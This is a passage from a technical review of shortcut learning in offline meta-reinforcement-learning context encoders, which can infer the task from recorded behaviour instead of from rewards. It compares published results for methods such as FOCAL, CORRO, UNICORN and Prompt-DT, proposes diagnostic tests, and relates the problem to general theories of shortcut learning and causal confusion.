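The prediction held in all seven domains, with three training runs for each condition. However, the four domains without overlap are also the four in which the agent has to search for something hidden, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of overlap from that of the need to explore. The remedy was also partial. BOReL joins several episodes into one long trajectory, and Dorfman and colleagues replaced only the first or last half of each trajectory with another agent's behaviour. This weakened the correlation between task and behaviour but did not remove it, because the other half still came from the task's own agent.

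Dorfman and colleagues used the decoder to plot the agent's belief about where the reward was at each stage in Semi-circle, and the plots show how the failure arises. With relabelling, the belief starts out spread evenly over the semi-circle and narrows as the agent rules out one stretch after another. Without relabelling, the agent expects the reward at the first point it reaches on the semi-circle and fails to find the real goal. In the recordings, the point where an agent arrived was usually its goal, and the belief matches this pattern even when no reward appears.

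With the remedy in place, the ant searched along the semi-circle in its first episode, and in its second it went straight to the goal it had found. This was not the dominant behaviour in any of the recordings. BOReL outperformed PEARL and MBML, which act on a single guess about the task in each episode, even though PEARL had the advantage of training online.

### Where the recorded agents started

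For Ant-Semi-circle, Dorfman and colleagues also varied where the recorded agents began their episodes, but at test time the ant always started from the same position. They repeated the experiment with CQL, an offline algorithm that guards against overestimating the value of actions missing from the data.

| Starting positions in the recordings | Return, BOReL | Return, BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
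| Anywhere in a large area | 171.8 | 176.0 |
| The same area without the semi-circle | 102.8 | 116.6 |
| One fixed position | 99.2 | 112.4 |

CQL added between 4 and 14 points, less than the standard deviation across runs in each row, while varied starting positions added about 70. Nearly all of that 70-point gain disappeared when no episode could start on the semi-circle. Agents that start there have to move along or across it to reach their goals, which is probably the experience a searching ant needs. But even with a fixed start, the trained ant searched for the goal, although the recorded agents were unlikely to have travelled along the semi-circle.

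### Identifiable data and wrong inferences

Some of BOReL's failures may have occurred even though the data was, strictly speaking, enough to identify the task. The main comparisons used recordings with varied starting positions, so some agents must have started on the semi-circle away from their own goals and received no reward there. Proposition 2 requires only that such visits have a positive probability, so the recordings from Semi-circle and Ant-Semi-circle were probably identifiable. Dorfman and colleagues explain the misplaced belief by noting that the recorded trajectories *mostly* reach the goal, which suggests that counterexamples existed but were too rare for the network to learn from. Relabelling makes such counterexamples common and also weakens the link between behaviour and task, so we cannot tell from its success which change mattered.

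In the invented example of a robot on a line, the recorded agents step away from their targets 5% of the time. Both recordings therefore contain steps to the right, and the average reward for these steps differs between the two. This makes the data identifiable, and with enough of them a learner could estimate both reward functions, ignore the evidence from behaviour and infer the task correctly. However, the training objective may favour a different inference. A network that fits the training posterior perfectly still chooses the wrong task after ten unrewarded steps to the right.

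HalfCheetah-Vel provides evidence from trained networks. Dorfman and colleagues class it as likely to be identifiable because its rewards are dense. A cheetah with a high target speed must pass through lower speeds first, where it earns different rewards from a cheetah with a lower target. BOReL did well on this family without relabelling, but its test contexts came from its own policy. In Yuan and Lu's experiments, an offline version of PEARL scored −243 when policies for other tasks supplied the context, down from −31. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that all eight methods they tested also did worse with context from other tasks' policies.

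Yuan and Lu also trained an encoder with the true task descriptions as an additional target, and its return barely changed, from −31.6 to −32.1. The descriptions add information, so this doesn't cleanly test what an encoder can learn from the recordings alone. But this encoder still had to infer the target speed from the same kind of context as the others, and it did so even when the behaviour suggested a different speed. The contexts therefore held enough information to identify the task, and offline PEARL's encoder had not learnt to use it.

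## Evidence from running tasks

The wrong-way runs that Li, Vuong and colleagues saw in 2019 were the first sign that trained networks take the shortcut. They used ten training directions and eight test directions, all from a 120-degree arc. The separate ant policies that BCQ learnt from the recordings scored an average of 957 per episode, slightly more than the 921 scored by the agents that made the recordings, so the recordings were good enough to learn from. The distillation loss was also low, so the remaining suspected cause was the step in which the policy infers its task from a context it has collected itself.

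The argument is by elimination and doesn't establish what went wrong inside the encoder. An unfamiliar context could also produce a z that the policy never received in training, and the robot might then run in any direction. Li, Vuong and colleagues report that the policy "often" ran the wrong way, but not how often, by what angle, or whether it followed the direction of its context.

Their narrow arc also makes return a poor measure of how accurately a policy aims, since a policy can misjudge the direction in nearly every task and still earn about two thirds of the possible return. The velocity reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and its target direction. An ant that always ran down the middle of the arc would earn on average 83% of what a perfectly aimed ant of the same speed earns. An ant that picked a random direction from the arc would earn 68%,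 and its reward would be negative only when it was more than 90 degrees off target, which would happen about 6% of the time.

### A humanoid that need not run

In the original HumanoidDir, moving in the wrong direction hardly affected the score, which is why a policy trained on one direction could match task-specific training on the others. Over a 200-step episode, a robot that stands still earns 1,000 in upright bonuses, minus small penalties, and policies from both kinds of training scored slightly below 1,000. Videos of the task-specific agents show most of them standing near the starting point. A policy can do well on this benchmark without inferring anything about its task, so a good score is no evidence that it avoided the shortcut.

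The modified version, HumanoidDir-M, only partly fixes this. Agents trained on a single task scored about 2,116. If the upright bonus remains 5, an agent can earn nearly half that score by standing still.

A later experiment shows how misleading humanoid returns can be. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline PEARL and four other methods on 20 directions within 90 degrees of straight ahead. They then fitted regressions to predict the target direction from z. For offline PEARL on the humanoid, the typical error was 1.36 radians, or 78 degrees. Always guessing "straight ahead" would give an error of about 1.5 radians if the test directions were evenly spread, so offline PEARL's z held almost no information about direction.

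Yet offline PEARL had the highest return of the five methods when each policy collected its own contexts, scoring 67 on a scale from 0 (a random agent) to 100 (an expert). It also scored 59 on new directions between 90 and 135 degrees from straight ahead, where a robot that runs straight ahead loses velocity reward. A bonus for staying upright would explain both scores. Offline PEARL can't have earned them by inferring the direction correctly, because z did not contain the correct direction.

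### Contexts from agents trained on other tasks

Experimenters can test the encoder more directly by choosing which policy collects the context. Yuan and Lu did this in 2022, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same test in 2024. They train an agent on each task and save copies of it at many stages of training. Each copy then acts in every test task, whichever task it was trained for, and one episode, usually of 200 steps, serves as the context. The encoder turns this episode into z, the context-conditioned policy acts on z, and the experimenters average the returns over all test tasks and saved copies. In the matched condition, the context is instead an episode from the recording of the test task.

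"Mismatched" is a loose label for the first condition, because the pool includes agents trained for the right direction, as well as early copies that had barely learnt to move.

HalfCheetah-Dir gives the clearest results because it has only two tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain a fall in return. The table shows averages over six training runs. UNICORN-SS and UNICORN-SUP come from Li, Zhang and colleagues, and CORRO comes from Yuan and Lu. CSRO extends FOCAL's loss with a penalty on information about states and actions. "Supervised" trains its encoder using only the policy and critic losses. MACAW has no encoder and instead updates the policy's weights on the context.

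| Method | Matched context | Mismatched context | Implied share of wrong-way runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN-SS | 1307 | 1296 | Under 1% |
| UNICORN-SUP | 1296 | 1130 | 6% |
| Supervised | 962 | 782 | 9% |
| FOCAL | 1186 | 861 | 14% |
| CSRO | 1180 | 458 | 31% |
| MACAW | 1155 | 450 | 31% |
| CORRO | 704 | 245 | 33% |
| Prompt-DT | 1176 | −25 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the two averages, not counted from individual runs. The calculation assumes that the cheetah always runs as fast as it does with matched contexts and that only its direction changes. If a share p of its runs go the wrong way, the return falls from R to about R(1 − 2p).

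A policy that copies the running direction in its context runs the right way when the collector was trained for the task's direction, which is about half the time, and the wrong way otherwise. Its average return should therefore be close to zero.

The same prediction holds for any policy that ignores rewards, even if it does not copy. The saved agents behave identically in both tasks, because the physics is the same and they don't respond to rewards. A policy that reads only states and actions would make the same mixture of runs in both tasks. Any speed that earns it reward in one task loses it the same amount in the other. With equal numbers of both tasks, its average reward is zero minus the control costs.

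Prompt-DT's score of −25 fits this prediction. A cheetah that stood still or always ran forward would also score about zero, but Prompt-DT scored 1176 with matched contexts, so it can run in either direction depending on the context. Copying is therefore the most natural explanation. Every other method averaged well above zero, so each made some use of the rewards, including FOCAL, whose loss does not push the encoder to use rewards rather than behaviour.

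Returns varied widely between runs. FOCAL's mismatched returns had a standard deviation of 253, so its fall from 1186 to 861 is only about twice the standard error. CORRO's matched returns had a standard deviation of 450, and some of its runs evidently failed even with contexts from the right agent. CSRO's fall of 722 is too large to be explained by this variation.

In HalfCheetah-Dir, CORRO and CSRO did much worse than FOCAL with mismatched contexts, although both were designed to keep behaviour out of z. This fits poorly with Li, Zhang and colleagues' account of the field's progress, in which methods become increasingly robust from FOCAL through CORRO and CSRO to UNICORN.

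Li, Zhang and colleagues also replaced Prompt-DT's raw prompt with a learned z. With mismatched contexts, the resulting transformer scored 652 using FOCAL's loss and 1186 using UNICORN-SS's loss. A transformer can therefore avoid Prompt-DT's collapse, and whether it does depends mostly on how it learns to represent the context.

### Ants and target speeds

Yuan and Lu trained each method on 20 tasks and tested it on 20 others, with five runs per method. They tried matched contexts, mismatched contexts, and contexts from a policy that acts at random. Unlike the one above, their "Supervised" encoder learns from the true task descriptions.

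| Method | Ant-Dir: matched | Mismatched | Random | HalfCheetah-Vel: matched | Mismatched | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 136 | 132 | 150 | −32 | −32 | −38 |
| Offline PEARL | 155 | 142 | 148 | −31 | −243 | −35 |
| FOCAL | 110 | 54 | 90 | −38 | −204 | −42 |
| CORRO | 157 | 155 | 163 | −34 | −90 | −43 |

In this version of Ant-Dir, the targets cover the full circle and the reward is the velocity along the target direction. A policy that ignored rewards would again average about zero, because it would run towards the target as often as away from it. Offline PEARL scored 142, so its encoder must have inferred most directions from the rewards, even though nothing in its training was designed to make it do so. FOCAL lost half of its return, as it would if half of its runs followed the context and half followed the target.

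HalfCheetah-Vel looks quite different. The reward at each step is minus the gap between the cheetah's speed and its target speed, less a penalty for effort. Targets are spread evenly between 0 and 3. If the cheetah copies the speed of an agent trained for another random target, the average gap is 1, which lowers the return by 200 over an episode. Offline PEARL loses 31 even with matched contexts, so the predicted return is −231. The observed return of −243 is close to this, and half-trained collectors that ran too slowly could account for the rest.

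A cheetah that ignored its context and always ran at 1.5 would have an average gap of 0.75 and lose 150, plus effort. No policy that ignores rewards can do better than this in the mismatched test. Offline PEARL and FOCAL did considerably worse, so the contexts misled them. CORRO did better than −150, so it must have used the rewards, though it still scored 56 lower than with matched contexts.

Random contexts did little harm to any method in HalfCheetah-Vel. A random policy moves the same way whatever the target speed, so only the rewards in its contexts can identify the task. Offline PEARL scored −35 with random contexts, far better than the −150 achievable without rewards, so its encoder had learnt to use rewards. But when the context came from another task's agent, the encoder relied more on behaviour than on rewards.

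The 2019 explanation by Li, Vuong and colleagues, that the encoder depends only on states and actions, is too simple for this case. Offline PEARL behaves more like the learner in the invented example with noisy rewards, which uses both behaviour and reward to infer the task but gives behaviour too much weight. It does so even though the cheetah's rewards contain no noise.

Random contexts are probably so harmless because of how Yuan and Lu recorded their data. Each recording follows an agent's learning from its first random movements to skilled running, so random movement occurs in every task's recording and is not associated with any particular task. By contrast, the FOCAL point robot that did much worse with random contexts had trained only on expert recordings.

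It is harder to explain why offline PEARL copied speeds but not directions. Yuan and Lu's ants were slow. Their return of 155 over 200 steps means an average speed of less than 0.8 towards the target. Slow, clumsy ants with different targets may visit many of the same states, which would make their behaviour a poor clue to the task.

An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues is evidence that overlap is not the whole explanation. They trained several methods on Ant-Dir recordings of different quality. Expert recordings should overlap least and so produce the strongest shortcut, but after training on them, FOCAL's return was 229 with matched contexts and 246 with mismatched ones. UNICORN-SS and CSRO also did slightly better with mismatched contexts after training on medium-quality data. These differences are within the variation between runs, but a collapse to zero would have been obvious.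 Prompt-DT and MACAW did collapse after training on expert data. Prompt-DT's return fell from 78 with matched contexts to 1 with mismatched ones, and MACAW's fell from 88 to 1.

On the standard mixture of recordings, Prompt-DT scored 1 in Ant-Dir with matched contexts and 0 with mismatched ones. It had not learnt the task at all, so mismatched contexts could not make its performance much worse.

### When reruns disagree

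Yuan and Lu report a mismatched return of −204 for FOCAL in HalfCheetah-Vel, while Li, Zhang and colleagues report −97. A policy can reach −150 without rewards. If both groups used the same range of target speeds, the first result would mean that contexts misled FOCAL badly, and the second that it still relied on rewards to a useful degree.

The two groups probably tested different versions of FOCAL. In Yuan and Lu's version, the encoder learns from whole trajectories, while Li, Zhang and colleagues list FOCAL among the methods that encode single transitions. The two groups also used different algorithms to train the policy.

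Yuan and Lu's ablations suggest that the encoder explains the disagreement. When they gave FOCAL a contrastive loss like CORRO's but kept the whole trajectories, it scored −208. When they trained on single transitions and drew the contrasting examples directly from other tasks' recordings, the score was −98, almost exactly what FOCAL scored in the later rerun. They argue that a trajectory reveals more about the agent that produced it than isolated transitions do. The comparison across papers is only suggestive, but the encoder is a better explanation than chance, since the standard deviations between runs were below 10 in both.

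CORRO has performed less well in other researchers' experiments. In HalfCheetah-Vel, its mismatched return was −90 in Yuan and Lu's experiments but −112 in the rerun, below FOCAL's. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found it worse than FOCAL in Ant-Dir, with 120 against 173, which reverses Yuan and Lu's ranking.

Results for offline PEARL vary even more. Its training diverged in the Ant-Dir experiments of Li, Vuong and colleagues. Yuan and Lu found it among the best methods, and mismatched contexts reduced its performance only slightly. In the experiments of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues, it scored 29 out of 100 on familiar directions, both with recorded contexts and with contexts it collected itself.

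Offline PEARL's z contained almost no information about the target, as on the humanoid, so the small gap between conditions in the last result is not evidence of robustness. An ant that ran straight ahead in every task at a little under half the expert's speed would score about 29 on the familiar directions and −17 on the new ones beyond 90 degrees, close to offline PEARL's −19 and −20 on the new ones. The gap is small both when an encoder infers the task correctly from rewards and when a policy ignores its context, and only the level of return distinguishes the two cases.

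### When the policy collects its own context

Contexts from other tasks' agents make a good diagnostic test, but a deployed policy would usually have to gather its own. Two recent sets of experiments compare recorded contexts with self-collected ones. In Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues' experiments, the policy starts from a fixed initial z, while in Qian and colleagues' it starts with random actions and then acts on its current estimate of the task. The table compares their results for familiar directions in Ant-Dir with those of the mismatched tests. Returns are not comparable between rows because the scales and recordings differ, but the percentage losses can be roughly compared.

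| Experiment | Who collects the test context | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Lu | Saved agents from all tasks | 110 to 54 (−51%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Saved agents from all tasks | 217 to 173 (−20%) | 276 to 233 (−16%) | 267 to 236 (−12%) |
| Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues | The trained policy | 61 to 42 (−30%) | 65 to 55 (−16%) | 62 to 41 (−34%) |
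| Qian and colleagues | Random actions, then the trained policy | 194 to 115 (−41%) | 141 to 109 (−23%) | 210 to 140 (−33%) |

UNICORN lost only 12% in its designers' test but about a third in the other two. This may be partly because a pool of saved agents provides contexts of every kind, including helpful ones, whereas a policy that collects its own context depends on its first guess. Other groups may also have tuned UNICORN less carefully than its designers did.

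Misread behaviour may not explain all of these losses. Qian and colleagues include the random actions at the start of the episode in the return they measure, so every method loses some reward before it can infer anything. In HalfCheetah-Vel, FOCAL's return fell from −36 to −57 and UNICORN's from −32 to −56. MetaSTAR, which Qian and colleagues designed to keep behaviour out of z, fell just as much, from −33 to −60. Since the loss was as large with a defence against the shortcut as without one, the shortcut is unlikely to be its cause.

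In Ant-Dir, by contrast, MetaSTAR fell only from 236 to 230. The random opening evidently has little effect on performance there, so the other methods' larger drops more likely come from errors in inferring the task or acting on it. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, because each method had only three training runs and the standard deviations were 27 to 48.

If encoders exploit differences in behaviour, removing information about behaviour from z should help most in task families where the experts for different tasks act most differently. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues also tested this prediction by comparing the average distance between the experts' action distributions in each family with the gain from adding a loss term that does this. The correlation was 0.75 for familiar tasks and 0.69 for new ones. Both are in the predicted direction, but neither is significant at the usual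 5% level (p = 0.058 and 0.086).

### Measuring direction instead of return

Robots that behave differently can get the same average return. UNICORN-SS kept 88% of its Ant-Dir return in the mismatched test. Every ant might have run 28 degrees off target, or 6% of them might have run in exactly the opposite direction while the rest ran perfectly. All of them might also have run the right way but 12% more slowly, which need not involve any mistake about the task.

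Recent studies mostly examine z. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used regression to predict the ant's target direction from z. A linear model had a typical error of 35 degrees with FOCAL's z and 26 degrees with z from their own method, ER-TRL. A more flexible model had errors of 28 and 25 degrees, so much of FOCAL's apparent disadvantage came from how the information was arranged in its z. Qian and colleagues measured distances between representations and found that MetaSTAR gives similar z to tasks with similar target speeds.

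Such tests show that z distinguishes the tasks, but not which evidence the encoder used. If the context for each task comes from an agent trained on that task, an encoder that uses only the agent's behaviour will also predict the target well and place similar tasks close together.

Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their plots by having the whole pool of saved agents collect contexts in each Ant-Dir task. FOCAL's representations still formed clearly separate groups by task, and looked if anything better than those of UNICORN-SS. Since the same agents had acted in every task, the encoder must have used the rewards to separate the tasks. FOCAL's lower return may therefore arise partly later, when the policy acts on z. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that FOCAL pushes all tasks apart equally and so loses the similarities between neighbouring directions. A two-dimensional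 plot is weak evidence, but this one gives a reason not to blame every low return on the shortcut.

Measuring heading error would be a simple improvement. For each run, the experimenter would record the angles between the robot's average velocity and two directions: its target and the direction in which the context's collector ran. A robot that copies its context would have a small angle to the collector's direction, whatever its target. One that receives an unfamiliar z and behaves erratically would have large angles to both. In HalfCheetah-Dir, counting forward runs for each of the four combinations of target and context direction would be enough. The two combinations in which the directions differ are the informative ones, and the published averages mix them with the other two.

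Swapping the rewards would test the encoder's use of them directly. Take a recorded context from HalfCheetah-Dir and keep every state, action and next state. If the original reward at some step is r = v − k, where v is the velocity in the target direction and k the control cost, the opposite task would have given

r′ = −v − k = −r − 2k

A step at speed 2 with a control cost of 0.1 earns 1.9 in one task and −2.1 in the other. The experimenter gives the encoder both versions of the context, which differ only in their rewards, and runs the policy with each resulting z. If the encoder ignores rewards, the two z are identical and the cheetah runs the same way both times. If rewards determine which task the encoder infers, the cheetah runs in opposite directions. The share of contexts for which the direction changes measures how often rewards outweigh behaviour.

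For ants, the experimenter can compute the rewards for any new target and measure how far the robot's heading turns with it. The policy is inferring the task from the rewards if the heading turns as far as the target, and from the behaviour if the heading doesn't change. Both versions of the test require only the reward formula, which is known for all of these simulated tasks, with no new training or recordings.

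Swapping rewards can create combinations that never occurred in training, such as an expert forward run with consistently poor rewards. An encoder might respond badly to these simply because they are unfamiliar. Repeating the swap on contexts from the early, random part of the recordings would control for this, since every task's recordings pair random movements with that task's own rewards. Offline PEARL's results in HalfCheetah-Vel suggest that the inferred speed would follow the swapped rewards in random contexts, but much less in contexts from skilled agents.

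## General explanations of shortcut learning

Neural networks in many fields do well on familiar data by relying on features their designers never meant them to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these cases under one name and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it.

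Geirhos and colleagues' smallest example is a set of images of stars and moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. At least three features are each enough to classify these images correctly: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and the object's location. A test on new images with the same layout cannot show which feature a network uses. The small network they trained passed such a test, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape.

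For a context encoder, matched contexts correspond to new images with the same layout, and mismatched contexts to images in which the stars and moons have moved. Geirhos and colleagues also favour tests in which two cues conflict, such as a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. In a mismatched context, behaviour and reward conflict in the same way, because they indicate different tasks. This part of the general account has therefore been tested directly on context encoders, and Prompt-DT's collapse in HalfCheetah-Dir fits the definition exactly.

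We can write down the intended rule for the encoder, which is the posterior over tasks without the factor for the behaviour policy. Geirhos and colleagues observe that formalising the intended rule is mostly impossible for complex problems, so in this respect the encoder is an easier case than most.

The definition identifies shortcuts but doesn't explain why a network learns one rule when another would fit the data equally well. If rewards are noisy, behaviour can be the better evidence in training, and no special explanation is necessary. But encoders also neglect rewards that contain no noise, which does need explaining. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut learning", a term that doesn't specify the mechanism. More specific theories are based on the simplicity of a feature, the order in which a network learns features, and how easily it can extract them.

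### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules, is a common explanation of why large networks generalise well, but "simple" often remains vague. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it requires. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, a single cut separates them. The paper's 5-slab feature requires four cuts because positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

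They trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features across examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the 5-slab features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the 5-slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was absent.

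In a further experiment, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while 7-slab features predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved that simplicity bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer on a stylised dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it more thoroughly for such networks.

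In HalfCheetah-Dir, a single threshold at zero velocity separates expert recordings of the two tasks. Reward alone doesn't separate them, because both experts earn high rewards. To identify the task from rewards, an encoder has to combine them with velocity. The task is "forward" if reward and velocity have the same sign and "backward" if their signs differ. On a plot of reward against velocity, the boundary for this rule is two crossing lines. Simplicity bias therefore predicts that the encoder will use velocity and neglect reward.

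On this account, the reward is at a disadvantage because an encoder can interpret it only in combination with velocity. It doesn't matter that the reward is one number alongside dozens of state and action values. The networks in the slab experiment relied on one input out of 250 because it was the simplest, and Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that depend on a single pixel.

A simple rule can also use the reward and still be a shortcut. In HalfCheetah-Vel, leaving effort aside, the reward r is minus the gap between the cheetah's speed v and its target speed. An agent that is learning the task speeds up from rest towards its target, so for most of its recording

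target speed = v − r

This rule is linear and fits such recordings better than copying the speed does. It also works on random contexts, where the speed v is close to zero. It fails when the policy that collects the context runs faster than the target. If the target is 1 and that policy runs at 1.5, the reward is −0.5 and the rule gives a target of 2.

Offline PEARL's results in Yuan and Lu's experiments partly match this rule, since only mismatched contexts seriously hurt its performance. If the collectors ran at the speeds of other tasks and the cheetah never ran faster than 3, the highest target speed, the rule would give a return of about −181. Slow, half-trained collectors would bring the return closer to zero. The observed return of −243 is worse, so the encoder probably relied on behaviour as well. Still, a large loss on mismatched contexts doesn't prove that an encoder ignores rewards.

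If simplicity bias were as extreme in context encoders as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues observed in classifiers, an encoder would ignore rewards completely whenever behaviour is enough to identify the task. Results from context encoders don't support this. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained FOCAL on expert Ant-Dir recordings, which should come closest to that condition, it did no worse with mismatched contexts than with matched ones. Either the expert ants behaved more alike than one would expect, or the bias is much weaker in this encoder than in the classifiers.

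### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue that a network can neglect useful features because it learns others faster. They study cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which for two classes is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) on each example, where m is the margin by which the network favours the correct class. The slope of this loss, which drives learning, has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, but 0.007 once a quickly learnt feature has raised the margin to 5. Features that take longer to learn then receive about one seventy-fifth of the original signal, however predictive they are.

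Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar phenomenon in animals, the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learnt to expect food after a light flash sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable cue also predicts food.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. This is relevant to recordings of capable agents, where nearly every step shows behaviour suited to the task and few steps show what reward the wrong behaviour would earn. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extend the idea to features of different strength. For a simplified network with two features whose learning interacts, they prove that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the other.

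They also propose a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that the margin on one feature cannot keep growing and use up the gradient. They tested it by training a network to distinguish blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, so a network could do well overall by associating blond hair with women. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst group. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

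Their result on coloured digits looks stronger but is harder to interpret. The network had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit's colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time at test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. However, a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape agreed with the label only 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better evidence in training, and an ideal Bayesian would have followed it whenever the two disagreed. Similarly, in the invented example of the robot with noisy rewards, behaviour outweighed reward without any bias in the learner. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues also point out that all the methods in this comparison could use the test environment for tuning.

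Their theorem covers cross-entropy, so it doesn't apply directly to FOCAL, whose loss depends on distances between representations. But FOCAL's training signal fades in a similar way. With the constants from the earlier example (β = 1, n = 2, ε = 0.1), the loss pushes contexts from different recordings apart 34 times more weakly at a distance of 2 than at a distance of 0.5. It stops pulling contexts from the same recording together once they have the same z. An encoder that has separated the recordings by velocity would therefore receive little further signal to use rewards.

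UNICORN-SUP fits the theory more closely because it trains its encoder with cross-entropy to identify the task. In HalfCheetah-Dir, it lost only about half as large a share of its return as FOCAL did when contexts were mismatched, so cross-entropy evidently did not make the shortcut especially severe. Any starvation was incomplete, since the encoder still used rewards.

### Predictivity and availability

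Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, argue that the notion of strength in the starvation theory mixes two properties, predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract the feature from its input). Amplifying a feature, by repeating it or giving it larger values, should make it more available, while nesting it inside nonlinear transformations should make it less available.

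To vary the two properties separately, they generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often. They then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, using a measure of shortcut bias that runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does. When a shortcut that was right 85% of the time was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, networks relied on it too heavily, and deeper networks did so more. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53.

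The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a coloured circle and a coloured square in each picture, with the colours indicating the class. When they made the circle more available by drawing it four times as large as the square, a standard image classifier relied on it too much, even when the circle's colour predicted the class less reliably than the square's.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, they derived a formula for the trade-off. A network of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

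a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. Amplifying the less reliable feature by about a quarter more than the other is therefore enough to make it dominant. Linear networks have no such bias. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold matters less than the finding that availability can outweigh predictivity.

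On this account, the reward is at a disadvantage because it is one number among many. A cheetah's running direction affects its velocity, limb movements, actions and next state, so the encoder receives the same information repeatedly. If forty inputs each carried this signal as strongly as a single reward input, their combined signal would be √40, or about 6.3, times as large. The number of inputs made no difference in the slab experiment because each slab was a separate, complicated feature, whereas here many inputs repeat one simple feature.

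The reward is also more deeply nested, since the encoder must combine it with velocity, but its numerical scale could offset part of this disadvantage. Availability is therefore easy to test by multiplying every reward by ten before it enters the encoder. The data would contain the same information, and the rule for reading it would need as many cuts, so simplicity as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measure it would not change. If availability matters, the inferred task should follow swapped rewards more often than it did before the scaling.

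Gradient starvation would also predict that larger rewards help, because they strengthen the reward feature. Varying the order of training would test for starvation. One encoder could train first on random movement, where only rewards distinguish the tasks, and then on expert recordings, while another trains on the same data in the opposite order. If the feature learnt first starves the other, the encoder that starts with random movement should use rewards more.

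These predictions are analogies, because the experiments behind all three theories used classifiers. Published results for context encoders show that shortcuts occur, but not whether simplicity, learning order or availability causes them. Two papers extend the general ideas to other systems. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses availability to explain why robot policies rely on backgrounds, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats a language-model reward model's preference for long or flattering answers as a shortcut. Both build on the earlier accounts, so they add new examples more than they help decide between the mechanisms.

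### Wrong cause, wrong goal or wrong task

Two other failures of learned policies resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion. They differ in what the policy gets wrong.

| Failure | Example of a misleading cue | What the policy gets wrong | Is reward an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | A brake light on the dashboard | What causes the expert's action | No |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The right-hand end of a game level | Which goal to pursue | Usually not |
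| Shortcut in a context encoder | The direction in which the recorded robot ran | Which task is present | Yes |

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, study policies that learn to predict an expert's actions. In their example, a driver's dashboard has a light that comes on when the car brakes. The light predicts braking very well in recordings of the driver, so a network trained on them can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

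To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in several games and control tasks. In Pong, the policy with this addition predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite earlier driving experiments in which a policy given the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (0.834 against 0.989). When driving, however, it covered a shorter distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the number of collisions varied widely.

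*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the "copycat problem" and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues identify the same combination of low error on recordings and poor performance in use.

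In both causal confusion and the context shortcut, the learner's own actions can produce the evidence that misleads it. But a causally confused policy chooses the wrong action for the task, whereas a context-conditioned policy can choose the right actions for the task that z represents when z represents the wrong task. Hiding the misleading input can help a driving policy, which doesn't need to see the brake light, but the encoder needs velocity to infer the task from the reward.

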